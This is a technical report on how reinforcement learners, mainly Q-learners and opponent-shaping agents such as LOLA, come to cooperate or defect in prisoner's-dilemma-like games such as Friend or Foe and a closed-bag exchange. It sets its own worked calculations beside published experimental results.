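Most reinforcement learners take some actions at random to keep learning what each one earns. Suppose the exploiting agent tosses a coin in 2% of rounds and chooses Foe in the rest. It then chooses Friend 1% of the time, so Foe earns the other agent 0.005 more than Friend on average. This difference is enough to lower the other agent's probability of choosing Friend from 80% to 10% in about 720 time units and to 1% in about 1,200. If the exploiter tosses a coin in 10% of rounds, the decline is five times as fast.

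This agrees with a result that Laraki and Mertikopoulos cite and extend: a weakly dominated action dies out if the opposing action that exposes it always stays above some fixed level. They also prove that weakly dominated actions die out under a "second-order" learning rule however the opponent plays, provided the learner starts without a built-in push toward either action. An ordinary learner adds up the payoff advantage of one action over another and bases its choice on the total. For the agent that falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the lifetime total in favor of Foe is only about 0.8 pots. A second-order learner also adds up its running totals, so even if Foe's advantage disappears, the earlier total keeps adding to the score and the agent keeps moving toward Foe.

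Some kinds of exploration preserve cooperation instead. Many Q-learners use a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher estimated payoffs more likely and actions with equal estimates equally likely. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) describes the long-run behavior of such learners by adding an exploration term to the replicator equation. An exploration rate sets how strongly this term pulls each agent toward choosing at random.

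At an exploration rate of 0.05, two agents that start Friend or Foe with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of choosing Friend settle at about 0.48 and 0.008. The first agent's estimates for both actions fall almost to zero, and because they are nearly equal, it chooses almost at random. Its partner's estimates clearly favor Foe, so it hardly explores at all. Lowering the exploration rate brings the agents even closer to 0.5 and 0. In the closed-bag exchange game, the same learning rule leaves both agents cooperating less than 2% of the time.

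Biologists found a similar effect with mutation. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2011) reviews work showing that weakly dominated actions can survive even as mutation becomes arbitrarily rare. Mutation exposes these actions to selection, but it also reintroduces them. Suppose both Friend or Foe players drift slowly toward choosing at random, and the player who gives the pot away drifts twice as fast as the exploiter. That player then settles near a one-third chance of choosing Friend, however slow the two drifts are. So the exploiter's exploration ends the giving only if it outweighs the other player's drift toward random play.

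### Learning rules that keep some cooperation

The replicator equation describes only some learning rules, and others can preserve even strictly dominated actions. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) proved that any deterministic evolutionary rule meeting four mild conditions fails to eliminate such actions in some games. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) found that they can remain very common when agents tend to copy the majority. A population that already leaves full bags could therefore continue to do so through conformity.

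Agents can also keep cooperating because they test their options too few times. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, model a large population in which an agent occasionally tries each action k times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. With one test of each action, everyone ends up defecting. With two or more, a stable population can contain between 28% and 50% cooperators if greed and fear are each below (R − P)/(k − 1).

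Suppose almost everyone in the closed-bag game cheats, and an agent tests each kind of bag twice. If it receives a full bag in exchange for one of its two full bags, it gains 2 points in that test and loses 1 in the other, an average of ½. Its two empty bags probably both went to cheats and earned 0, so the agent starts cooperating. Each agent has two chances to meet a cooperator, so cooperation spreads when it is rare. The population settles at roughly a quarter cooperators, within the range of 24% to 33% that Arigapudi and colleagues prove for two tests when fear is below their limit. With four tests, one exchange with a cooperator no longer makes up for three losses, and a population of cheats keeps cheating.

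Their proofs assume that fear is above zero, so they do not cover Friend or Foe, where tied payoffs affect the outcome. An agent that tests each action once earns nothing from either if both opponents choose Foe. If agents break such ties by tossing a coin, the population settles at about 41% Friend. If they always break them in favor of Foe, cooperation disappears. The 41% is close to the 45% of contestants who chose Friend on the American show, but those contestants played only once and could not test either action first.

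Arigapudi and colleagues compare their model with results from 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which Mengel collected from 16 papers for a 2018 review. Subjects cooperated 37% of the time on average. They cooperated less when fear was higher, but greed made no difference, as the model predicts for small samples. Other explanations, such as errors or concern for cooperative partners, can also account for the 37% rate, but Arigapudi and colleagues argue that these explanations fit the effects of greed and fear less well.

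Two Q-learners can also fall into cycles of cooperation, because each updates only its value estimate for the action it takes. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studied Q-learners with no memory of past moves in a family of prisoner's dilemmas, with 1,000 simulations for each level of gain from joint cooperation. The agents learned mutual defection only when that gain was low. When it was high, they mostly cooperated, with occasional spells of defection. When both agents switched to defecting, their value estimates for defection fell almost at once and they returned to cooperation. Without memory, the agents cannot be retaliating, although the pattern looks like punishment.

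*Learned Collusion* (2023) found less durable cooperation between two simple Q-learners. Cooperative phases alternated with disorganized ones until the agents' estimates fell so far that they got stuck defecting for long periods. More experimentation helped them escape but also made cooperation harder to sustain. Both studies concern ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, so they apply more directly to closed-bag exchange than to Friend or Foe. They also pair the same two learners every round, which lets the agents' estimates rise and fall together, a link that is missing when an agent meets a stranger each time.

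### The weak prisoner's dilemma on a grid

Friend or Foe has the payoff structure of the weak prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have studied for decades. In that game, two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, and every other payoff is 0. Doubling the payoffs of Friend or Foe with a pot of 1 gives this game with b = 2. Martin Nowak and Robert May popularized the weak prisoner's dilemma in 1992 with a model of players on a grid who copied their most successful neighbors. Most later studies set b between 1 and 2, so the temptation to defect is smaller than on the television show.

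On a grid, cooperators can survive by forming clusters. Suppose each player has four neighbors, plays all of them and adds up the payoffs. With b = 2, a cooperator on the edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbors and earns 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbor and earns 2, so a defector who copies the more successful neighbor will start to cooperate. A cooperator at a corner of the cluster earns 2, the same as the defector. With the bag payoffs, scaled so that mutual cooperation also pays 1, the edge cooperator earns 2.5, which is still more than the defector's 2, but the corner cooperator earns only 1. Fear therefore weakens a cluster wherever its members have several defecting neighbors.

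Clusters protect cooperation only if agents copy each other. An agent that learns from its own payoffs can discover that defecting would earn it more. The cooperator at the edge of the cluster who earns 3 in the weak game would earn 6 by defecting against its three cooperating neighbors.

Even so, *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that cooperation among Q-learners on a grid did not fall to zero as the temptation b increased. The population settled into a mixture of cooperation and defection, and agents that stayed in place cooperated more when more of the grid was empty. The study attributes the mixture to agents learning what they earn when everyone defects. Because the agents keep the same neighbors for many rounds, the mixture may resemble the cycles between paired Q-learners more than a series of one-shot games.

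Exploration has mixed effects on the grid too. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploration undermines cooperation when all agents share one policy. It varies greed and fear separately, each from 0 to 1, so its cases with no fear are weak dilemmas. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) uses the weak game with b between 1 and 2 and finds that exploration can help cooperation if it depends on reputation. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also gives Q-learners reputations in the weak game. It runs each simulation for 100,000 steps and measures cooperation over the last 5,000, which reduces the risk of mistaking a slow decline for a stable level.

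In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), agents could refuse to play. Each agent had two small neural networks, one to choose which of its four neighbors to play and one to choose whether to cooperate. Two neighbors played only if both chose to, and an agent had to make the same move with all its partners. The agents learned to avoid defectors and prefer cooperators, and cooperators formed clusters. Agents in this model cooperated more and earned more than agents in a comparison model based on imitation.

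Ren and Zeng's agents learned from rewards averaged over past rounds, with a setting that controlled how quickly older rounds lost weight. At 0.5 the average reached back 7 rounds, and at 0.9 it reached back 44. Agents with longer memories learned more efficiently. The training signal also compared each agent's payoff with the population average for agents who had made the opposite choice. The agents could therefore recognize a cheat and refuse to deal with it, while a contestant in the final round of Friend or Foe has to play whoever is there.

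## Repeated play between independent learners

When two agents meet repeatedly and remember the last round, an agent that cheats can lose future trades. Independent learners aren't told to punish cheating, so they have to discover retaliation by trial and error. In experiments they sometimes do, but they often settle on defection even where patient players could sustain cooperation. Some apparent cooperation also involves no punishment. Calculations for the two games are again original to this report unless a study is named.

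### A few rounds of Q-learning

A Q-learner that remembers only the last round of the bag exchange can face four situations: both bags were full, both were empty, it cheated, or its partner cheated. It keeps an estimate for each kind of bag in each situation, which makes eight numbers. After every round it updates one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × best Q(s′)]

- s is the situation before the round and a is the action the agent took.
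- Q(s, a) is its estimate of the long-run payoff of taking that action in that situation.
- r is the payoff it has just received.
- s′ is the new situation, and best Q(s′) is the higher of the agent's two estimates there.
- δ is the discount factor.
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence.

Suppose a buyer learns with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, and all eight estimates start at 20, the value of fair swaps forever (2/(1 − 0.9)). For now, the dealer follows a fixed rule and leaves a full bag only after a fair swap. The last swap was fair, and the buyer tries leaving an empty bag.

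| Round | Last round | Buyer leaves | Dealer leaves | Buyer's payoff | Estimate that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair swap | Empty | Full | 4 | Empty after a fair swap: 20 → 20.4 |
| 2 | Buyer cheated | Empty | Empty | 0 | Empty after cheating: 20 → 19.6 |
| 3 | Both empty | Empty | Empty | 0 | Empty after two empty bags: 20 → 19.6 |
| 4 | Both empty | Full | Empty | −1 | Full after two empty bags: 20 → 19.4 |

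In the first round, for example, the new evidence is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from 20 toward 22. In the fourth round, the buyer leaves a full bag because the estimate for a full bag is still 20, while the estimate for an empty bag has dropped to 19.6.

The buyer has earned 3 points in four rounds, when honest trade would have earned it 8. Yet after a fair swap, it still estimates a higher return from cheating (20.4) than from trading honestly (20). Its losses have lowered its estimates for the situations that follow cheating, but the estimate for cheating itself will fall only if the buyer gets back to a fair swap and cheats again. Cheating stops looking better than honest trade once the buyer's best estimate for the situation after cheating is below about 17.8, because 4 + 0.9 × 17.8 is about 20. So the dealer has to punish cheating for long enough to lower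 that estimate, and the buyer has to experience the punishment more than once.

### What has to happen by chance

A dealer that is also learning may not keep punishing cheating. Its estimates change during the same rounds, so it may start leaving full bags for a cheat or empty ones for an honest partner. For mutual retaliation to become established, both agents must happen to swap fairly and to answer cheating with an empty bag, and they must keep doing so until both sets of estimates reflect these habits.

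A memory-one strategy names one action for each of the four situations, so there are 16 of them. If the starting preferences were random, a pair would begin with any given combination of strategies once in 256 runs. These five matter most in the experiments:

| Strategy | After a fair swap | After being cheated | After cheating | After two empty bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
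| Tit for tat | Full | Empty | Full | Empty |
| Grim trigger | Full | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Pavlov | Full | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Lose-shift | Empty | Empty | Empty | Full |

According to Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov (also called "win-stay, lose-shift") can be stable when two Q-learners use the same strategy. Tit for tat cannot, because after a single defection the two agents would keep defecting in turn, and one of them would do better to stop.

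Grim trigger and Pavlov have opposite weaknesses. If two agents follow this version of grim trigger and one of them slips, they return to honest trade only when both happen to try a full bag in the same round. When each agent picks a bag at random in 10% of rounds, this happens about once in 400 rounds. At 1% it happens once in 40,000. Two Pavlov players recover from a slip after one round of empty bags, but that single round is also the whole punishment. Pavlov deters cheating only if

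δ > (T − R)/(R − P),

meaning that the loss in the next round outweighs the gain in this one. In the bag exchange, cheating a Pavlov partner gains 2 points at once and costs 2 in the next round, which counts for slightly less. The ratio is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The ratio for Friend or Foe is also 1. In both games, grim trigger is therefore the only one of the three stable strategies that sustains cooperation, and it is the one that recovers worst from accidents.

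An agent's settings strongly affect whether it learns to cooperate and keeps cooperating. Without memory of earlier rounds, it cannot respond to cheating. If its discount factor δ is low, later punishment barely affects its value estimates. A low learning rate makes it slow to react to a short run of fair swaps or punished rounds, while a high one lets a single accident overturn what it has learned. Agents discover cooperation through exploration, but exploration also causes the accidental defections that break it up.

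### Early experiments

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites ran early experiments, published in 1996 as *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their Q-learners all learned the best reply to a partner that always played tit-for-tat. Two Q-learners had more trouble learning to play each other, because each one's behavior kept changing as it learned. Agents with longer memories and longer periods of exploration did best.

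In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache showed that agents can also start cooperating by chance and then keep cooperating. Their agents compared each payoff with an aspiration level instead of using Q-learning. An agent became more likely to repeat an action if its payoff was above this level, and less likely if it was below.

With an aspiration of 1 in the bag exchange, a fair swap satisfies both traders and two empty bags satisfy neither. If one cheats, only the cheat is satisfied, and the victim becomes more likely to cheat next time. A fair swap is the only outcome that both traders grow more likely to repeat, so a chance run of fair swaps can lock them into honest trade. The same holds for Friend or Foe with a pot of 4. It stops holding if the aspiration is above 2, because even fair swaps then disappoint, or below 0, because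 two empty bags are then good enough. Macy and Flache found that letting aspirations adjust to experience made things worse, because agents got used to both cooperation and defection.

A group at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania then tried Q-learning on several games. *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* (Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues, 2002) uses a game in which a player gains nothing by betraying a cooperator. If both hunters cooperate, they catch a stag worth 5 to each. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both chase hares, while a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Greed is therefore −2 and fear is 1, which makes the stag hunt almost the reverse of Friend or Foe.

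After 500 rounds, both Q-learners were cooperating in about 73% of 5,000 runs and defecting in 13%. Against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, a Q-learner always ended up cooperating. It needed nearly all 500 rounds when it remembered one round, but about 180 when it remembered four.

Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, studied a wider set of games, some with payoffs almost identical to those of the games here. They ran each game 100 times, with 200,000 rounds per run, a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.95, and counted outcomes over the last 100 rounds. Some agents explored at random in 1% of rounds throughout. Others used a softmax rule that started with a lot of exploration and gradually reduced it to about the same level.

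| Game | Exploration | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bags (5, 3, 1, 0) | Constant | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| Closed bags (5, 3, 1, 0) | Softmax | 8% | 18% | 75% |
| Close to Friend or Foe (5.95, 3, 0.05, 0) | Constant | 5% | 46% | 48% |
| Close to Friend or Foe (5.95, 3, 0.05, 0) | Softmax | 5% | 49% | 45% |
| Donation game (4.5, 3, 1.5, 0) | Constant | 12% | 3% | 85% |
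| Donation game (4.5, 3, 1.5, 0) | Softmax | 78% | 15% | 6% |

The two kinds of exploration produced different results in the table, although Kimbrough and Lu describe them as being in essential agreement. Softmax cut mutual cooperation in the bag exchange from 35% to 8% and raised it in the donation game from 12% to 78%. With 100 runs each, these differences are too large to be due to chance. A single cooperation rate for "Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma" therefore means little without the payoffs and the exploration rule.

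Kimbrough and Lu also ran the stag hunt with the payoffs that Fang and colleagues had used. After 200,000 rounds, mutual cooperation reached 89% with constant exploration and 97% with softmax. Fear alone did little harm at this level, while agents in the near-copy of Friend or Foe, who faced almost pure greed, rarely shared. The comparison is rough because greed in that game is about three times as large as fear in the stag hunt. When they raised fear in the stag hunt to 3 points, mutual cooperation dropped to 53% and 35%, respectively.

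### From mutual defection to cooperation

These experiments show that Q-learners can end up cooperating, but not why. In a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners must end up cooperating under certain conditions. The proof covers self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. Both players use the same table of estimates, which initially favors defection in every state.

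The proof also needs some optimistic starting values, meaning that the estimates for certain untried actions are higher than the payoffs from constant defection can justify. Without exploration, the agents then pass through three phases:

1. Both defect round after round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks toward its true value, P/(1 − δ), while the untested estimate for cooperating there stays where it was. Eventually it is the higher of the two, and both players switch in the same round. They are now playing lose-shift.
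2. Lose-shift makes them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each time they defect after cooperating, they earn only P, and the estimate for doing so sinks. Once it falls below the untested estimate for continuing to cooperate, they stop defecting. They are now playing Pavlov.
3. They cooperate in every round. The estimate for cooperating rises toward R/(1 − δ), so nothing prompts another switch.

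Agents that explore still reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if their learning and exploration rates are small enough. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6 and 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, small rates made cooperation likely, but agents with an exploration rate of 0.2 never learned to cooperate. Agents that used a small neural network instead of a table also went from constant defection to Pavlov.

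The theorem assumes that Pavlov can deter cheating, so it does not apply to the bag exchange or Friend or Foe. It also relies on the shared table, because two separate agents would not normally stop defecting in the same round. An agent that cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff, which lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They point to simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which separate learners kept moving between strategies but still played Pavlov most of the time.

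### How Q-learners compare with people

In the discussion paper *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave Q-learners the same repeated dilemmas that people had played in laboratories. The temptation payoff was 50, the payoff for mutual defection was 25 and the sucker's payoff was 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. When R is 40, the safer-bet threshold described earlier is 0.61, almost the same as the 0.6 of the bag exchange.

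Each pair of agents, with a memory of one round and a learning rate of 0.15, trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or for a billion rounds at most. Exploration faded away during training. The agents then played 1,000 more rounds, and the researchers repeated this with 1,000 pairs for each setting. For people, the discount factor was the chance that a match would go on for another round. These are the cooperation rates:

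| Discount factor | Q-learners, R = 32 / 40 / 48 | People, R = 32 / 40 / 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 0% / 3% | 8% / 21% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 0.4% / 31% | 19% / 60% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 39% / 66% | 36% / 80% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 55% / 60% | 52% / 83% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where the agents almost never cooperated, even though grim trigger can sustain cooperation there and 0.75 is well above the safer-bet threshold.

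More exploration widened the differences between settings. In the baseline, each estimate got about 20 purely random trials during training. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation at R = 40 rose from 55% to 85% with a discount factor of 0.95, slightly above the human rate, but fell from 39% to about 20% with a discount factor of 0.9. The learning rate mattered mainly at its lowest values. In the four settings with R of at least 40 and a discount factor of at least 0.9, about 70% of agents with a learning rate of 0.05 always defected, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Remembering two or three rounds instead of one made no consistent difference.

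People and agents also used different strategies to cooperate. In the same four settings, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for 83% to 95% of people's strategies. The agents hardly ever learned grim trigger, which is the only stable cooperative strategy in the bag exchange. They mostly learned lose-shift and Pavlov, along with some tit for tat. At R = 48, lose-shift was the most common, used by 56% of agents at δ = 0.9 and 64% at δ = 0.95. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is why the agents' cooperation rate fell as they became more patient.

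With R = 32, δ = 0.95 and heavy exploration, 92% of Kasberger and colleagues' agents always defected. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they consider Pavlov an equilibrium in that game, but by the formula above it is not. Cheating a Pavlov partner gains 18 points and loses only 7 in the next round, so the agents had good reason not to play Pavlov.

The comparison with people is limited because the agents had finished learning before the researchers measured anything, whereas the human figures include people's first attempts. People also changed partners between matches, while each agent kept the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues reshuffled agents among groups of ten after each match, cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two of the twelve settings. Lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. A larger group also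 trains for longer, so the change of partners may not be the only cause.

### Retaliation or artifact?

Critics have argued that such cooperation is a by-product of how researchers set up the agents. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, attribute the best-known version of this argument to Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who studied pricing programs and argued that they cooperate largely because they gradually stop exploring. Two agents that happen to be cooperating when exploration stops will keep cooperating, since neither tries anything else. What looks like a system of rewards and punishments may therefore be a by-product of learning.

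There is good evidence for part of this. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues requires both players to switch at the same moment, which a shared table guarantees. The memoryless Q-learners described earlier also cooperated, although they could not retaliate. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), Arthur Dolgopolov analyzed which outcome survives among such agents as experimentation dies out, and derived a formula that predicts cooperation or defection from the learning rate and the payoffs. Whether an agent cooperates can thus depend on its learning rate, which has nothing to do with its partner's behavior. Kasberger and colleagues also cite work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes on pricing programs that update their estimates for the actions they did not take as well as the one they took. These programs' prices soon fell to the competitive level.

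Lose-shift is the clearest case of cooperation without effective punishment. A player who defects when a lose-shift partner cooperates collects the full temptation payoff, and after one round of mutual defection the partner cooperates again. If the lose-shift agents at R = 48 and δ = 0.95 were playing each other, they account for about 32 percentage points of the 60% cooperation rate. Lose-shift appeared under several sets of initial estimates. When the agents had to keep exploring in at least 5% of rounds, Pavlov and unconditional cooperation partly replaced it.

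Meylahn and Schäfer answer the objection most directly. They gave each agent its own table and never let exploration fade. Their agents do not settle on one strategy, so they measured how much time the agents spent on each. For every combination of settings, they started ten runs from very different estimates and continued them for 200 million rounds. Under some settings, all ten runs reached the same mix of strategies, so a lucky start cannot explain the result. Under some of these settings, the agents used cooperative strategies most of the time, so cooperation does not need fading exploration or a shared table.

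Meylahn and Schäfer predict when this happens by comparing how easily chance can dislodge Pavlov and constant defection. In each case, the weak point is the situation in which the agent's two estimates are closest together. When exploration is rare, Pavlov is the harder to dislodge if

δ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

The numerator is greed plus fear, as in the safer-bet threshold, but the denominator is only the gain from mutual cooperation. More exploration raises the threshold. Across 13,680 combinations of settings, the full formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at separating mostly cooperative from mostly defecting pairs, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. But the count of cooperative strategies includes lose-shift, so a pair that passes this test is not necessarily retaliating.

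The threshold for the bag exchange is 3/2, so the formula predicts that agents who never stop exploring will mostly defect, however patient they are. Kimbrough and Lu found 35% cooperation, which is roughly consistent with this prediction. Their runs were also a thousand times shorter, so some pairs may not have had time to leave a pattern they had reached by luck.

In the Düsseldorf game with R = 40, the threshold is also about 1.5, yet up to 85% of choices were cooperative. Fading exploration is a likely reason, and if so, the critics are right about that game. But Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula only up to δ = 0.85, and the approximation becomes less accurate as δ rises. At R = 48 the threshold is 0.65, and cooperation could persist under constant exploration. The objection is therefore strongest for games like the bag exchange, where defection is tempting, and weakest where mutual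 cooperation yields nearly as much as cheating.

### Taking turns in Friend or Foe

Little of this applies directly to Friend or Foe. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues does not cover it, and Meylahn and Schäfer assume that P is greater than S. Applying Meylahn and Schäfer's formula anyway gives a threshold of exactly 1, so exploring agents should not settle on sharing. The Düsseldorf game has a lot of fear and, at R = 48, almost no greed, so its mix of strategies may not hold in Friend or Foe, though its broad finding that patience and a higher reward help probably does. The lock-in that Macy and Flache described should work similarly, because it needs only an aspiration between nothing and half the pot.

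Agents in Friend or Foe can also cooperate by taking turns claiming the pot, which pays as much on average as sharing it. An agent that remembers the last round can learn to choose Friend after taking the pot and Foe after giving it away. The agent that takes the pot first does slightly better because its pots come sooner.

Turn-taking should be easier to sustain in Friend or Foe than in the bag exchange. The agent whose turn it is to give earns nothing whichever move it chooses, because its partner is choosing Foe. If giving brings its own turn sooner, Friend has the higher long-run value at any discount factor δ above zero. In the bag exchange, a trader who leaves a full bag for a cheat loses 1 point now to gain 4 next month, which is worthwhile only if δ is above ¼, and the pair still earns less than it would from honest trade. Turn-taking is hard to start in both games because two identical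 agents must come to do opposite things.

The closest experiment is one by Kimbrough and Lu with payoffs of 5.95, 3, 0.05 and 0, nearly those of Friend or Foe with a pot of 6. Both agents cooperated in only 5% of rounds, exactly one defected in nearly half, and both defected in 45% to 48%. The published totals are averages over 100 runs, so it is unclear whether the agents in a pair took turns exploiting each other or one always exploited the other. With softmax exploration, each agent earned about 24% of the pot per round, less than the 37.5% they would have averaged by tossing a coin.

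The game of chicken provides better evidence of turn-taking. Kimbrough and Lu ran 100 trials with payoffs of 3 for taking, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for giving way and 0 for mutual defection. The agents strictly alternated in 10 trials, and in another 13 they cycled through both one-sided outcomes and mutual cooperation. These patterns recovered quickly from small disturbances. Since Friend or Foe borders on chicken, its learners may alternate too, but testing this would require recording the order of moves.

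### Friend-or-foe Q-learning

*Friend-or-Foe Q-learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), by the computer scientist Michael Littman, often turns up in searches for Friend or Foe and reinforcement learning, but it is unrelated to the television show, which first aired in 2002. Its method labels every other agent as a friend that helps the learner or a foe that works against it. The learner estimates the value of each combination of its own and the other agents' actions. With a friend, it picks the action that is best if the other agent does whatever suits the learner. With a foe, it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

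These rules suit games in which two agents' interests are either identical or directly opposed, but in Friend or Foe they only partly conflict. The learner's best outcome is to win the whole pot of 1 by choosing Foe while its partner chooses Friend. Under the friend rule, the learner assumes its partner will choose Friend, so it chooses Foe. Under the foe rule, the learner has no reason to prefer either action, because the worst outcome of both is 0. In the closed-bag exchange, the learner leaves an empty bag under either rule, to gain 4 under the friend rule and to avoid losing 1 under the foe rule.

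## Agents that take account of how the other learns

The first agent to try retaliation usually scores lower as a result. Suppose a buyer in the closed-bag exchange plays tit for tat against a dealer who tosses a coin each month to decide whether to leave a full bag. The buyer averages 1.25 points a month, but would average 2 by always leaving an empty bag. The buyer gives up 0.75 points a month by rewarding the dealer's full bags, and this leads to a later gain only if the dealer learns from the reward. An independent learner treats the dealer's behavior as fixed, so it takes account of the loss but not the possible gain.

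Opponent shaping builds that return into the learning rule. Researchers have tested it mainly on a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs rescale to T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. This is the donation game compared earlier with the two games. The scores below use this scale, so steady mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 points a round and mutual defection earns 0. The figures for the bag exchange and Friend or Foe are again this report's own calculations.

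### The extra term in LOLA

The best-known shaping rule is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. An ordinary gradient learner, which papers on shaping call a naive learner, adjusts its strategy by

change in θ₁ = α × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

- θ₁ stands for the numbers that define the agent's strategy, such as its probability of cooperating after each outcome.
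- V₁ is the agent's expected payoff over the whole repeated game.
- α is its learning rate.

LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take one such step too, and asks how the agent's own strategy affects that step:

change in θ₁ = α × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

Here θ₂ and V₂ belong to the partner, and η, the look-ahead rate, is the learning rate the agent assumes for the partner. The first factor in the new term is how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's strategy. The second is how much the agent can cause that change by altering the partner's incentives. If the partner's strategy consists of several numbers, the agent multiplies the two factors for each number and adds up the products.

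Take a buyer who leaves a full bag with one probability after receiving a full bag, and with another after receiving an empty one. The dealer ignores the past and leaves a full bag with a fixed probability, which it adjusts by learning. All three probabilities start at ½, and both traders count their average payoff over a long game. The table shows the pull on each of the buyer's two habits, and the same calculation for the other games:

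| | Friend or Foe, pot of 4 | Closed bags | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient on either habit | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Added term: cooperating after cooperation | +6η | +10.5η | +16η |
| Added term: cooperating after defection | −12η | −14η | −16η |
| Look-ahead rate above which rewarding grows | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.063 |

The ordinary gradient pushes the buyer to cheat in both situations. The added term favors tit for tat, answering a full bag with a full bag and an empty bag with an empty one. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the buyer becomes more honest toward an honest dealer, but with a rate of 0.05 it drifts into cheating, as a naive learner does. In Friend or Foe, the term favors punishment twice as strongly as reward.

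This requires memory. In a one-shot game, the added term is the gain from the partner's cooperation multiplied by (fear minus greed). The term is zero in the donation game and negative in the other two. The more often a contestant chooses Friend, the more the partner gains by choosing Foe, so a one-shot shaper has an extra reason to choose Foe itself.

Foerster and colleagues ran the repeated game 50 times with a discount factor of 0.96, using agents that remembered only the last round. Pairs of naive learners averaged 0.04 points a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.88 and played tit for tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to 1.66.

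When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 1.44 points and the naive learner earned 0.92. Two naive learners had earned 0.02 each, and two LOLA agents had earned 1.92 each. A naive learner would therefore have gained by switching to LOLA with either kind of partner, and the switch would also have raised its partner's score.

An agent cannot shape a partner that always defects and never learns. Against such a partner, an agent that has settled on tit for tat loses 2 points in the first round and nothing later. At a discount factor of 0.96, that lowers its average by 0.08 points a round.

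The calculation requires access to the partner's parameters, which a rival would normally hide, so Foerster and colleagues also let agents estimate them from the partner's moves. They tested both versions in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player each earn 1 point for taking any coin, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its color. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents with full access to the parameters took their own color about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate them.

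### When both agents shape

Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is naive. An agent could instead assume that its partner uses LOLA, which is second-order LOLA, or that its partner uses second-order LOLA, and so on. Moving from LOLA to second-order LOLA brought no gain. When a second-order agent was paired with a LOLA agent, it earned 1.66 points and its partner earned 1.72, and both would have done better if both had used plain LOLA.

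*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) showed that higher orders need not converge. Its method, consistent LOLA, trains neural networks to produce a pair of learning rules, each based on a correct prediction of the other. It converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method compared ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03, in line with the calculation above. At a rate of 1, consistent LOLA came close to the best possible total payoff. The paper's introduction states that the method does not find tit for tat in this game, but its results section describes a noisier strategy of the same kind.

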